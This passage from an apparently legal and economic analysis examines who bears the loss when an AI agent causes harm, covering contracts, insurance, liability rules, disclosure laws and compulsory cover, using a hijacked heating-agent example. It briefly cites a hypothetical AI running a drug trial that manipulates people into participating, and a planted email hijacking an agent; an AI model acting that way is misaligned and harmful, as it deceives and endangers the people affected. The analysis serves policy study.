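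The existing CFAA poses another obstacle because its section on civil claims rules out any action for "the negligent design or manufacture" of computer hardware or software. A developer sued for leaving out reasonable safeguards would argue that the victim's claim is for negligent design. Unless Congress removed or overrode that exclusion for AI agents, prosecutors could use the new test but victims of the attack could not. The proposal will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

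## How do contracts and insurance shift the loss?

Once the property manager has compensated the tenants, it will try to recover the money from the software firm or an insurer, but it may get little back. AI companies' standard terms make customers responsible for what their agents do and can limit a customer's claim to a year's fees. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. These limits don't reduce what the manager owes the tenants, so a small company can be left with a bill far larger than its annual income.

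### What AI companies' terms promise

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make customers responsible for their agents' actions, including purchases. Customers must give an agent clear instructions and appropriate limits, and supervise it as closely as the possible consequences require. The terms also warn customers, in capital letters, not to connect an outside app unless they know and trust it.

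Victims can use such clauses against the customer. If the software firm told the manager in its contract to set appropriate limits, and the manager set no minimum temperature, the tenants have written evidence that the manager ignored its supplier's advice.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. OpenAI promises to cover business customers against claims that its models' output infringes intellectual property. That promise would not cover a tenant's illness or a contractor's lost bookings. Features still in testing carry no indemnity.

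OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with business customers capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months and ruled out most claims for lost profits and other indirect losses. Both limits remain in the January 2026 version, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archived copy last captured in October. Neither applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

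The cap also does not apply to indemnities. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's own applications. If the software firm paid €2,000 a month for a model on those terms, it could normally recover at most €24,000 from the model's developer. But if the tenants sued the developer over the heating agent, the firm would have to cover the entire claim.

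According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI caps its liability to business users in Europe at twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is higher, as far as the law allows. A company that builds xAI's services into its own product remains responsible to xAI for each of its end users.

A model developer has a reasonable argument for a cap on its liability, since it charges the same price whether a customer connects the model to a calendar or to 300 boilers. The argument is weaker when the harm comes from a flaw in the model, which the customer cannot inspect or repair.

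### Banks and their customers' agents

Some of the most explicit clauses about agents come from banks. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, anyone who uses an agent on the bank's systems is responsible if it misinterprets instructions, "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". That wording covers unprompted misconduct. The agent must also identify itself as an AI agent and stay off the bank's systems if the bank asks.

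*‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because of the risk, in addition to using the clause. Citi's terms go further on liability by treating everything an outside company's agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

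Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who should be liable for payments that AI authorises. Albu adds that American lenders have also told regulators they are concerned that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. The banks therefore have a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep agents out.

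A bank's terms cannot override consumer law, and JPMorgan Chase states that its terms do not reduce its legal duties to clients. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer from a personal account usually loses no more than $50, and a contract cannot remove that protection. But a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave their password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to refuse that person's transfers. Banks will argue that this exception also covers customers who give their password to an AI agent.

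Customers could reply that an agent is not a person, but this may hurt their case, because if the agent is only a tool, the customer arguably made the transfer. Their argument is stronger if an outsider hijacks the agent, since they never gave the hijacker permission. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law. Regulators are already looking at whether banks' liability terms are unfair to customers, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

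### What a contract can and cannot change

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If the software firm's contract with the manager caps the firm's liability at €50,000, the cap limits what the manager can claim from the firm but not what the tenants can claim.

The new EU product liability directive goes further and bars manufacturers from using any contract term to limit their liability to an injured person, even one who agreed to the term. ActuIA stresses this point for companies that sell agents under their own brand. The UK's Consumer Protection Act contains a similar rule. Both laws still leave businesses largely free to divide the loss among themselves. For example, the directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a small company that supplied it with defective software.

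A contract can also help a victim. Courts rarely compensate pure economic loss in negligence, but they routinely award lost profits for breach of contract. If the contractor's login terms had made the manager responsible for whatever its agent did, as JPMorgan's terms do, the contractor could have sued the manager for the €400,000, or at least the part the manager could have foreseen. Rewriting the terms would have cost the contractor very little. A business can't protect itself this way against a company it has never dealt with.

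### Unfair terms

The manager might try to exclude liability for automated heating in the tenants' contracts. In the EU, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The EU's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that exclude liability for death or injury. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies much the same general test and bars businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

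American law varies by state. Courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable (grossly unfair) terms, and some states have stricter rules for housing. California, for example, does not let a residential lease waive the landlord's duty of care to prevent injury and property damage.

The manager has less protection against the software firm's €50,000 cap because it is a business. The EU's general rules on unfair terms cover only consumers, so a small company depends mainly on national law. German courts also review standard terms between businesses, and usually don't let a supplier exclude liability for gross negligence. The EU's Data Act protects businesses only against some terms about data that another company imposes on them.

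In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a supplier's standard limits on liability to be reasonable. If a term caps liability at a fixed sum, the court considers the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 but had £50 million of insurance, and the courts held the cap unreasonable. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits because the two businesses had negotiated with similar bargaining power.

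The manager would therefore be more likely to defeat the cap if the software firm had refused to negotiate and was insured for millions. American courts are more willing to enforce caps between businesses. California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but the software firm was at most careless.

### Which insurance policies would pay?

Many business insurance policies neither explicitly include nor exclude harm caused by AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". According to a report cited in Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, it accounts for more than 90% of their exposure to AI risks. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who advises the insurer Relm, told Douglas that existing policies already cover many AI losses. For example, a doctor's malpractice insurance can cover mistakes made with AI.

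No common policy fits the whole loss in the example, though actual wordings vary:

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Tenants' €80,000 | Contractor's €400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Accidental injury and property damage | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Cyber | Security failures and loss of data | Usually excluded | Possibly covered in variant A, doubtful in variant B |
| Professional liability | Financial loss from mistakes in professional services | Often excluded | Possibly covered, if managing repairs counts as a professional service |

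A cyber policy typically pays only if there was a security failure, such as unauthorised access to the insured company's systems. In variant A, the insurer could argue that the sender of the planted email never entered the manager's systems. The manager would answer that someone took control of its software without permission, and that most people buy cyber insurance to cover exactly this. In variant B, nobody attacked the agent, so the manager would need a policy that also covers accidental failures. In variant C, the malicious employee cannot insure himself against his own deliberate wrongdoing, but many policies protect an employer that knew nothing about it.

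### AI exclusions and dedicated cover

Lior believes cyber insurance began with exclusions, but she does not expect AI insurance to do so, because AI has so many uses. Some insurers have nevertheless chosen exclusions for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, which it defines as a trained system that can create content or responses.

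The insurer has the better argument that a command to a boiler is "content", because the model produces that command as text, though the manager could dispute this. This exclusion would remove the manager's most reliable cover, the general liability policy that would otherwise pay the tenants.

The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an even wider exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission for AI exclusions in 2025, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. Insurers have good reason to worry about agents, because a single malicious email could lead many customers to claim on the same day. Those losses would be harder to spread across customers than the cost of one burst pipe.

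Other companies sell cover specifically for AI, usually after testing the system:

- Armilla launched a policy in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system before insuring it.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, ties insurance to its own standard for agents. To meet the standard, a company must pass an audit of its safeguards, which includes attempts to hijack the agent or make it act unsafely.

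The manager should check what triggers payment. Under a policy that covers falling performance, the manager could claim if an update made the agent worse, but might have no claim if the agent had been just as easy to hijack when the insurer tested it. A small deployer may also be unable to arrange such a test, because the software firm controls the agent's code. It would be more practical for the firm to buy the cover and offer it to all its customers.

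### Do insurers make their customers more secure?

The best evidence comes from cyber insurance, since dedicated cover for AI agents is too new to have much of a claims record. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for proof of identity besides a password. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later incidents. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded functions, were almost six times less likely to suffer an incident, compared with only about 1.4 times for companies that used multi-factor authentication throughout.

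These figures are some evidence that insurers can identify useful precautions, but not that insurance caused companies to take them. Companies that harden their systems may be more careful in other ways too. Hardening is the closest equivalent to giving an agent fewer permissions, so an insurer that asked only about filters against prompt injection might miss the more useful precaution.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. One reason is that insurers often rely on what customers tell them about their security. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication on its servers.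 The insurer's condition had not prevented the attack, and the company lost its insurance when the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

Insurance can also make it harder to learn from an attack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that insurers often choose the lawyers who direct investigations, and that these lawyers discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong because the victims' lawyers might obtain the report. If the same happened after an agent caused harm, the tenants might get the raw logs but no explanation of them.

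Testing an agent before insuring it should work better than a questionnaire, because a customer can't pass just by giving the right answers. But the results soon go out of date, so an insurer would need to repeat the tests regularly, especially after major updates.

### Who bears the €480,000?

Suppose a court holds the manager liable for the full €480,000. The software firm's contract caps its liability to the manager at €50,000, and the manager's cyber policy excludes AI agents. The manager then bears at least €430,000. The manager would recover nothing from the firm if the firm had kept to the contract or had validly excluded this type of loss.

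Other policies and claims could change the result. The table assumes that the firm owes the manager the full €50,000 under their contract.

| Situation | Software firm bears | Insurer bears | Manager bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other source of money | €50,000 | €0 | €430,000 |
| The manager's general liability policy pays the tenants | €50,000 | €30,000 to €80,000 | €350,000 to €400,000 |
| The tenants recover from the software firm under the EU directive | €130,000 | €0 | €350,000 |
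| The same, but the manager must indemnify the firm against outsiders' claims | €50,000 | €0 | €430,000 |

An insurer that pays the tenants can usually take over the manager's claim against the firm, but the cap limits the insurer too. The insurer and the manager may then compete for the same €50,000, so the second row gives a range. In the third row, the firm might also recover part of its €80,000 payment from the manager under national law. A contract can undo the directive's effect between the two businesses, as the last row shows, but the tenants still receive their money.

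In every row, the manager bears most of the loss. If it earns €25 a month for each of its 300 flats, its annual revenue is €90,000. A bill of €430,000 is almost five years' revenue and could bankrupt the manager before it has paid everyone. English law lets victims of an insolvent company claim directly from its insurer, but only on the terms of the policy. An AI exclusion in a policy the contractor had never seen could therefore leave it without compensation.

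## Which incentives would reduce the harm?

A company will usually take a precaution if skipping it would cost the company more than taking it. In the example, neither the software firm nor the property manager can expect to pay for most of the €480,000 loss, so both are likely to do too little to prevent it. Making them liable for the whole loss would correct this, but only if they could pay. Many deployers could not, and for them compulsory insurance or limits built into the agent would probably work better. Researchers who measured the effects of similar laws found mostly modest improvements in safety, especially where a law only required companies to disclose what had gone wrong.

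### The economics of accidents

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. For example, if the contractor could protect its calendar by changing one setting, while the manager would have to hire a programmer, the contractor should bear the loss of its bookings.

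Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that this idea assumes one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident. That is rarely true of hijacking. A provider's filter blocks some malicious emails, and a deployer's permission limits reduce what the agent can do when the filter misses one, so it may be worth having both.

Shavell's model allows for any amount of care. If a company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm, society should want to minimise

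x + p(x) × h

The company should keep spending on precautions until another euro would prevent less than one euro of expected harm. This rule extends Judge Hand's formula beyond a single precaution.

Strict liability and negligence can both lead a company to spend the right amount on precautions. Under strict liability, the company pays for its precautions and any harm, so its costs match society's. Under negligence, it pays full damages only if it failed to take due care, so taking due care is cheaper. But a court applying negligence must decide which precautions were worth taking, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. Courts also can't demand care that they can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. With an AI agent, an example might be how carefully an employee reads an alert before dismissing it.

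### A model with invented figures

Suppose a hijacking would cause the same €480,000 loss as in the example. The provider can install a filter for €2,000 a year. The deployer can set permission limits on all the agent's accounts for €5,000 a year, much more than a minimum temperature alone would cost. All the figures except the loss are invented.

| Precautions | Yearly chance of a hijacking | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
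|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | €0 | €19,200 | €19,200 |
| Provider's filter | 2% | €2,000 | €9,600 | €11,600 |
| Deployer's limits | 1% | €5,000 | €4,800 | €9,800 |
| Both | 0.5% | €7,000 | €2,400 | €9,400 |

Having both precautions is best, although adding the filter to the limits saves only €400 a year. We assume for now that the two companies know these figures, can pay any damages and do not negotiate with each other.

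If the provider owes only the €80,000 that victims can recover under EU product liability, and the deployer owes nothing, neither company acts. The filter costs €2,000 but would reduce the provider's expected damages by only €1,600, from €3,200 to €1,600. The provider is responding rationally, not recklessly, to a rule that leaves out five-sixths of the harm.

If the deployer alone is strictly liable for the full loss, it sets the limits, because they cost €5,000 and reduce its expected damages by €14,400. The provider owes nothing, so it does not install the filter. The total cost is €9,800, close to the best result.

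An equal split can work less well, even though it sounds fairer. Each company would owe €240,000. The filter is worth €4,800 a year to the provider if the deployer sets no limits, but only €1,200 if the deployer sets them. The limits are worth €7,200 a year to the deployer without the filter and €3,600 with it. Each company therefore acts only if the other does not. Because the provider designs the product first, it can sell the agent without a filter and leave the deployer to set the limits.

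Suppose that, under negligence, courts require the provider to have the filter and the deployer to have the limits, and that a company pays the whole loss if it alone was careless. If the deployer has the limits, a provider without the filter would expect to pay €4,800 a year, so it spends the €2,000 on the filter. If the provider has the filter, a deployer without the limits would expect to pay €9,600, so it spends the €5,000 on the limits. Negligence does better here because, as Shavell's survey explains, it makes each company face the entire loss if only that company is careless, whereas a fixed split never makes both face the entire loss.

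This result depends on courts counting the contractor's €400,000. If they counted only the tenants' €80,000, the filter would prevent €1,600 of expected harm and the limits would prevent €2,400, and each measure would cost more than the harm it prevented. A court that applied Hand's formula correctly would then find neither company careless.

### A deployer with €100,000

Now suppose the deployer has only €100,000. Under strict liability it can lose no more than that, so its expected damages are €4,000 a year without limits and €1,000 with them. The limits would save it €3,000 but cost €5,000, so it doesn't adopt them.

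| Rule | Precautions if the deployer can pay | Total | Precautions if it has €100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider owes €80,000, deployer nothing | None | €19,200 | None | €19,200 |
| Strict liability for the deployer alone | Limits | €9,800 | None | €19,200 |
| Equal split | Filter or limits | €11,600 or €9,800 | Filter | €11,600 |
| Negligence, with due care from both | Both | €9,400 | Filter | €11,600 |

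Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is slightly less severe under negligence, because a careful company owes no damages, while under strict liability care only makes damages less likely. If the deployer were the only company liable and had €150,000, it would set the limits under negligence but not under strict liability. With €100,000, it would not set them under either rule.

A deployer with few assets also has little reason to insure itself. Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) describes someone who buys $100,000 of liability cover but could lose only $30,000 without it. Seven-tenths of the premium would pay for compensation that victims would not otherwise receive.

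### Using agents too much

Even with both precautions, an expected loss of €2,400 a year remains. Under negligence the victims bear it, because both companies were careful. Suppose the agent saves the manager €8,000 a year and the manager pays for both precautions, including the filter through the agent's price. The manager gains €1,000 and keeps using the agent. But the agent's full cost, including the expected loss, is €9,400, so society loses €1,400. Under strict liability the manager would also have to pay the €2,400, and so would give up the agent.

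Strict liability adds administrative costs, because victims can claim even when everyone was careful. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar victims receive. At that rate, compensating the remaining loss would cost another €2,400 a year on average. That expense may be justified for a very dangerous activity, but not for one that careful users make fairly safe. On similar grounds, Shavell (2024) defends the courts' practice of reserving strict liability for dangerous activities, since strict liability can reduce risk significantly only where significant risk remains.

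### When can a contract restore the best result?

If the provider and the deployer together owe the full loss, they can improve on a poor rule by negotiating. If only the deployer is strictly liable, and it is able to pay, the filter would save it another €2,400 a year once it has set the limits. It could therefore pay the provider €2,200 to install the filter, and both would gain. Their total gain is only €400, which an hour of a lawyer's time could cancel out. A provider avoids that problem if it offers the filter as a standard option to hundreds of customers.

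A contract can also help if the provider is strictly liable for everything and the deployer is poor. Once the provider has installed its filter, the deployer's limits would save the provider another €7,200 a year. The provider could offer a discount of a little over €5,000 to customers who set the limits, or refuse to sell the agent without them. But it must be able to check that customers keep the limits in place, which is easy if it runs the agent on its own servers and difficult if customers install the software themselves.

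If the law makes the two companies owe only €80,000, they would lose money by taking precautions even together, so no agreement between them will help. The contractor would then have to join the negotiation. The limits would reduce its expected loss by €12,000 a year, so it could afford to pay the manager to set them, or more simply issue a narrower login. Liability is most useful for protecting strangers such as Hugging Face, which had no chance to make such an agreement with OpenAI.

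### Do disclosure laws make companies more careful?

American laws on data breaches provide the best evidence on disclosure. Since 2003, every state has begun requiring companies to tell people when someone has obtained their personal data without permission. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare states that had such a law with states that did not yet have one.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, covered about twenty years and separated the laws' individual provisions. For each state that adopted a provision, the method built a comparison from a weighted mix of other states. The effects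 on reports of identity theft differed widely:

- Requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports by about 10%.
- Applying the law to encrypted data also reduced them by about 10%.
- The basic duty to notify consumers, and a right for victims to sue, reduced them by about 3% to 5%.
- Requiring notice even when a company judged the risk of harm to be low increased them by about 5%.

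Greenwood and Vaaler's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) used a similar comparison between states and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. The finding on the number of breaches is hard to interpret because a disclosure law also reveals breaches that companies would have hidden. The finding on misuse conflicts more directly with Kesari's. Together, the studies give some support to reporting to regulators but do not show that publicity alone makes companies safer.

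*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) studied precautions directly by tracking the web server software of 213,810 companies. It compared companies based in California, which passed the first such law in 2002, with those elsewhere. The law led Californian companies to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. One estimate put the difference at a third of a month for the average company. Companies with older software suffered more breaches, so this was a small improvement.

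One reason may be that customers rarely punish a company after a breach. In 2014 criminals stole the details of 56 million payment cards from Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied purchases made with one bank's debit cards at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. They found no evidence of lost business. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of around 15%, but visits, which they measured more precisely, did not fall noticeably.

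Reputation is likely to be an even weaker incentive with agents, because the people harmed are often not the company's customers. The tenants did not choose the heating agent, and the contractor never bought anything from the software firm. Notifying the people harmed also helps them less. People can block their cards after a data breach, but a letter about the heating failure would arrive after the pipes had burst. Reporting to a regulator is likely to work better for agents than notification, because an authority that receives reports from many companies can recognise when the same email is hijacking agents at several of them.

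### What does liability do to safety and innovation?

The evidence on product liability comes mainly from aircraft and medical devices. In 1994 Congress exempted makers of small aircraft from most product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to measure how owners and pilots responded. According to Tabarrok's summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the end of the makers' liability was associated with a drop of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. Owners and pilots apparently took more care, partly by flying less and differently, when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

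The study does not show that freeing AI providers from liability would make agents safer. The manufacturers had built these aircraft decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the study could not measure whether liability leads to safer designs. AI providers can often update an agent every day. Pilots also risk their own lives, whereas a property manager is not harmed when the flats are cold. The finding applies better to the contractor, which might issue logins with narrower permissions if it knew that nobody would compensate it.

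Liability can also make useful products unavailable. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared inventions in affected and unaffected fields before and after a sharp rise in the liability risk of American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Implant innovation fell substantially among the companies that depended on these suppliers, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

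A model developer is in a similar position to a polymer supplier. The developer may earn a few thousand euros a year from a firm whose heating agent could cause a loss of €480,000. If courts made the developer pay whenever such an agent failed, it might forbid customers to connect its model to heating systems. That would be a good result if those agents were too dangerous, but a bad one if cheap limits on their permissions would have made them safe. The comparison is weaker where the danger comes from the model itself, since a model, unlike an ordinary polymer, may follow instructions from strangers.

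Galasso and Luo's later *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* matched lawsuits against leading medical device companies with the companies' new products. After a lawsuit, both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new devices of the same type. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the companies' patenting did not slow down. The devices that were not launched may have been dangerous, so the decline is not necessarily a loss. This suggests that lawsuits over one risky use of AI agents would discourage similar products without stopping AI research in general.

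### Security rules and safe harbours

There is less evidence on rules that require specific precautions. In a 2014 study of American healthcare organisations, Kwon and Johnson found that investing in security before a breach was associated with fewer later failures, but that the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. One explanation is that companies under pressure buy what will satisfy an inspector rather than what they need. Other research reviewed by Hydari and colleagues found that security spending reduced breaches at less digital organisations but increased them at highly digital ones, perhaps because attackers took the spending as a sign of something worth stealing. A rule for agents should therefore require a testable result, such as an agent being unable to cancel other customers' bookings, rather than a level of spending.

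A safe harbour protects a company from a legal duty or claim if it has taken a listed precaution. For example, many breach notification laws exempt encrypted data. Murciano-Goroff reports that Miller and Tucker found such exemptions led organisations to encrypt more. But Miller and Tucker also found that hospitals with encryption software had no fewer publicised data losses overall. Kesari found that identity theft fell where the law also covered encrypted data, which is another reason for caution. Companies respond to a safe harbour, but they may take the listed precautions and neglect others.

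The same could happen with agents. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches. If a similar law protected everyone involved with an agent that had a filter, the provider in the model would install one, but the deployer would set no limits. The total cost would be €11,600, which is €2,200 more than with both precautions. A good safe harbour would therefore cover permissions as well as filters, protect only the company that took the precaution, and expire unless the company repeated its tests against new attacks.

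### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil is the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which people must pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. His main objection to negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran all the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

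Weil adds that following best practice may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Developers also know more about their models than regulators or judges do. Under strict liability, they would have to use that knowledge to protect others, because following a checklist would not excuse them from liability.

This argument fits OpenAI's hacking tests much better than the heating agent. Thousands of agents with their safeguards off remain dangerous even if their operator is careful, and the operator can choose how many tests to run. A heating agent with a minimum temperature and a narrow login is not dangerous in that way. For ordinary agents, negligence may be enough if it covers the full loss, including the contractor's.

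Victims would find either rule easier to use if courts inferred fault from what happened. Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining its data. Switching off the heating in 300 flats in a cold spell is a similar case. A negligence rule with this inference would give the tenants much of the practical benefit of strict liability, but a company could still defend itself by proving it had taken care.

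Critics object that strict liability would slow down useful innovation. Weil replies that if AI is worth more than the harm it causes, developers and their customers can afford to pay for the harm. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) says that developers and customers already capture most of the benefits, while outsiders bear most of the risk. The reply depends on that assumption, because if an agent also benefits people who pay nothing for it, a developer that must pay for all the harm may abandon a product that is good for society overall.

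### Open-weight models and small deployers

That assumption is least convincing for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. The developer may earn nothing from a hospital that uses its model, but could face a ruinous claim from someone harmed by a careless user. The developer also can't force users to install an update. Strict liability could therefore stop developers from publishing even models that do much more good than harm.

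If open-weight developers were completely exempt, a company could avoid liability by giving its model away and earning money from related services. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable even when someone causes harm with a modified version of its model. A reasonable compromise would make a business that sells an agent built on an open model liable for the full loss, and make the model's developer liable for negligence if it released the model despite a danger its own tests had revealed. The seller can add a filter and include the risk in its price. But if a small company downloads the model and builds its own agent, there is no seller to hold liable, and the company itself may own too little to cover the victim's loss.

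Liability doesn't cover some of the ways developers increase risk. In Weil's example, a developer publishes a model that helps competitors catch up, and the leading companies respond by rushing and taking less care. No victim could sue the first developer for that. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and a judgment against a company with no local assets may be impossible to enforce. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments. Safety research would still need public funding, because a company that pays for it cannot keep competitors from using the results.

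### Mandatory safeguards

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would rely mainly on regulation, using liability to fill gaps until governments have adopted proper rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the central problem. Weil also doubts that a regulator can write rules that would make the most advanced systems safe, short of banning them.

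Shavell's survey suggests that whether regulation or liability works better depends on the risk. Regulation works better when officials know which precautions are worthwhile, victims can't easily identify who harmed them, or companies couldn't pay for the damage. Liability works better when companies know more than officials do, and it costs little to administer if accidents are rare.

On these criteria, regulation suits the heating agent well, because the useful precautions are known and cheap and the manager could not pay €480,000. A law could require agents that control heating to have a minimum temperature that no user can override. It could also require agents with access to another company's system to use a login limited to their own task. The duty should fall on the provider wherever possible, because the provider can build the limits into every copy. If the duty fell on deployers,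 a regulator would have to inspect thousands of small ones individually. In the model, if the law required both precautions, the total cost would be €9,400 even if the deployer had no money.

Frontier tests are harder to regulate this way, because it is less certain which precautions will work against the next model. At the September US Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, recommended that evaluators work inside companies during development and internal use. Hobbhahn also wanted companies to preserve agents' written reasoning, Roll Call reports. Neither measure requires knowing in advance which safeguard will fail. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control.

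### Incident reporting

Incident reporting supports every other incentive. Courts need incident data to decide which precautions are reasonable, insurers need it to set premiums, and regulators need it to update their rules. Kesari's results suggest that reports should go to an authority first, and that the public should not receive large numbers of notices about minor events. The results are compatible with reporting near misses to an expert authority, which can learn from incidents that would only confuse consumers. Victims should still receive a direct warning, as they may need to change passwords or restore data.

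Stricter liability could make companies less willing to report incidents, because disclosure gives victims the evidence they need to sue. American aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for them. A similar rule for agents could protect companies from fines but still require them to compensate victims. Otherwise, a company could avoid paying for harm caused by its carelessness just by reporting it.

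Courts could also make concealment more expensive. Shavell explains that if a company pays for only a fraction of the harm it causes, damages should equal the harm divided by that fraction. For example, if only one in four hijackings is discovered, the company should pay four times the loss when it is caught. A company that reports an incident itself should pay only the actual loss, since a higher penalty for every incident would discourage disclosure. Reporting duties should also require companies to preserve their logs because, as Yao points out, the company most likely to be sued usually controls them.

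### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of the deployer with €100,000. A fair premium for full cover would be €19,200 a year without permission limits and €4,800 with them. The limits would cost €5,000 a year and cut the premium by €14,400, so the deployer would set them, and victims would receive full compensation. The deployer would not buy this cover voluntarily, because insurance and limits together would cost €9,800 a year, while doing nothing would cost it an expected €4,000 in damages.

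The solution works only if the insurer can observe the limits. If it charged every deployer the same premium, spending the €5,000 would not lower the deployer's premium, and insurance would remove even the weak incentive from the risk of losing its own assets. Shavell therefore warns that compulsory cover can make companies less careful. Yao suggests basing premiums on safeguards such as confirmation before risky acts. An insurer can check permissions through the software more easily than it can check how a person drives.

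Small deployers would still face higher costs, and some would stop using agents. That is the right result if an agent is worth less than the precautions and expected harm combined, but not if they stop because insurers with little data charge too much. If the provider bought the cover for all its customers, it would also have a reason to set safe defaults. The law could exempt agents that can't spend money, change other people's records or control equipment.

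In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil also proposed insurance requirements for developers that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Setting them would involve estimating how much harm each model could do, which Weil acknowledges will require better evaluation methods. Private insurers also can't cover a disaster that would bankrupt them, so compulsory insurance suits the heating agent better than the most extreme risks.

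### Punitive damages for near misses

For those extreme risks, Weil proposes making companies pay when a smaller incident shows that they had risked a catastrophe. Weil would use punitive damages, which normally punish especially bad conduct, to charge a company for harm that could have happened but did not. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. The company would compensate the victims for their injuries and also pay for the risk that a similar but more capable system would have waited and done far more damage.

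No court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the legal system. A company that expects to go bankrupt after causing €10 billion of harm has no financial reason to care whether the harm might be €10 trillion. Making it pay for that risk in advance, when it causes smaller incidents, would give it a reason. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests paying part of the money into a fund for AI safety. Weil also considers announcing the rule before the first case, which matters because a penalty nobody expects can't influence anyone's precautions.

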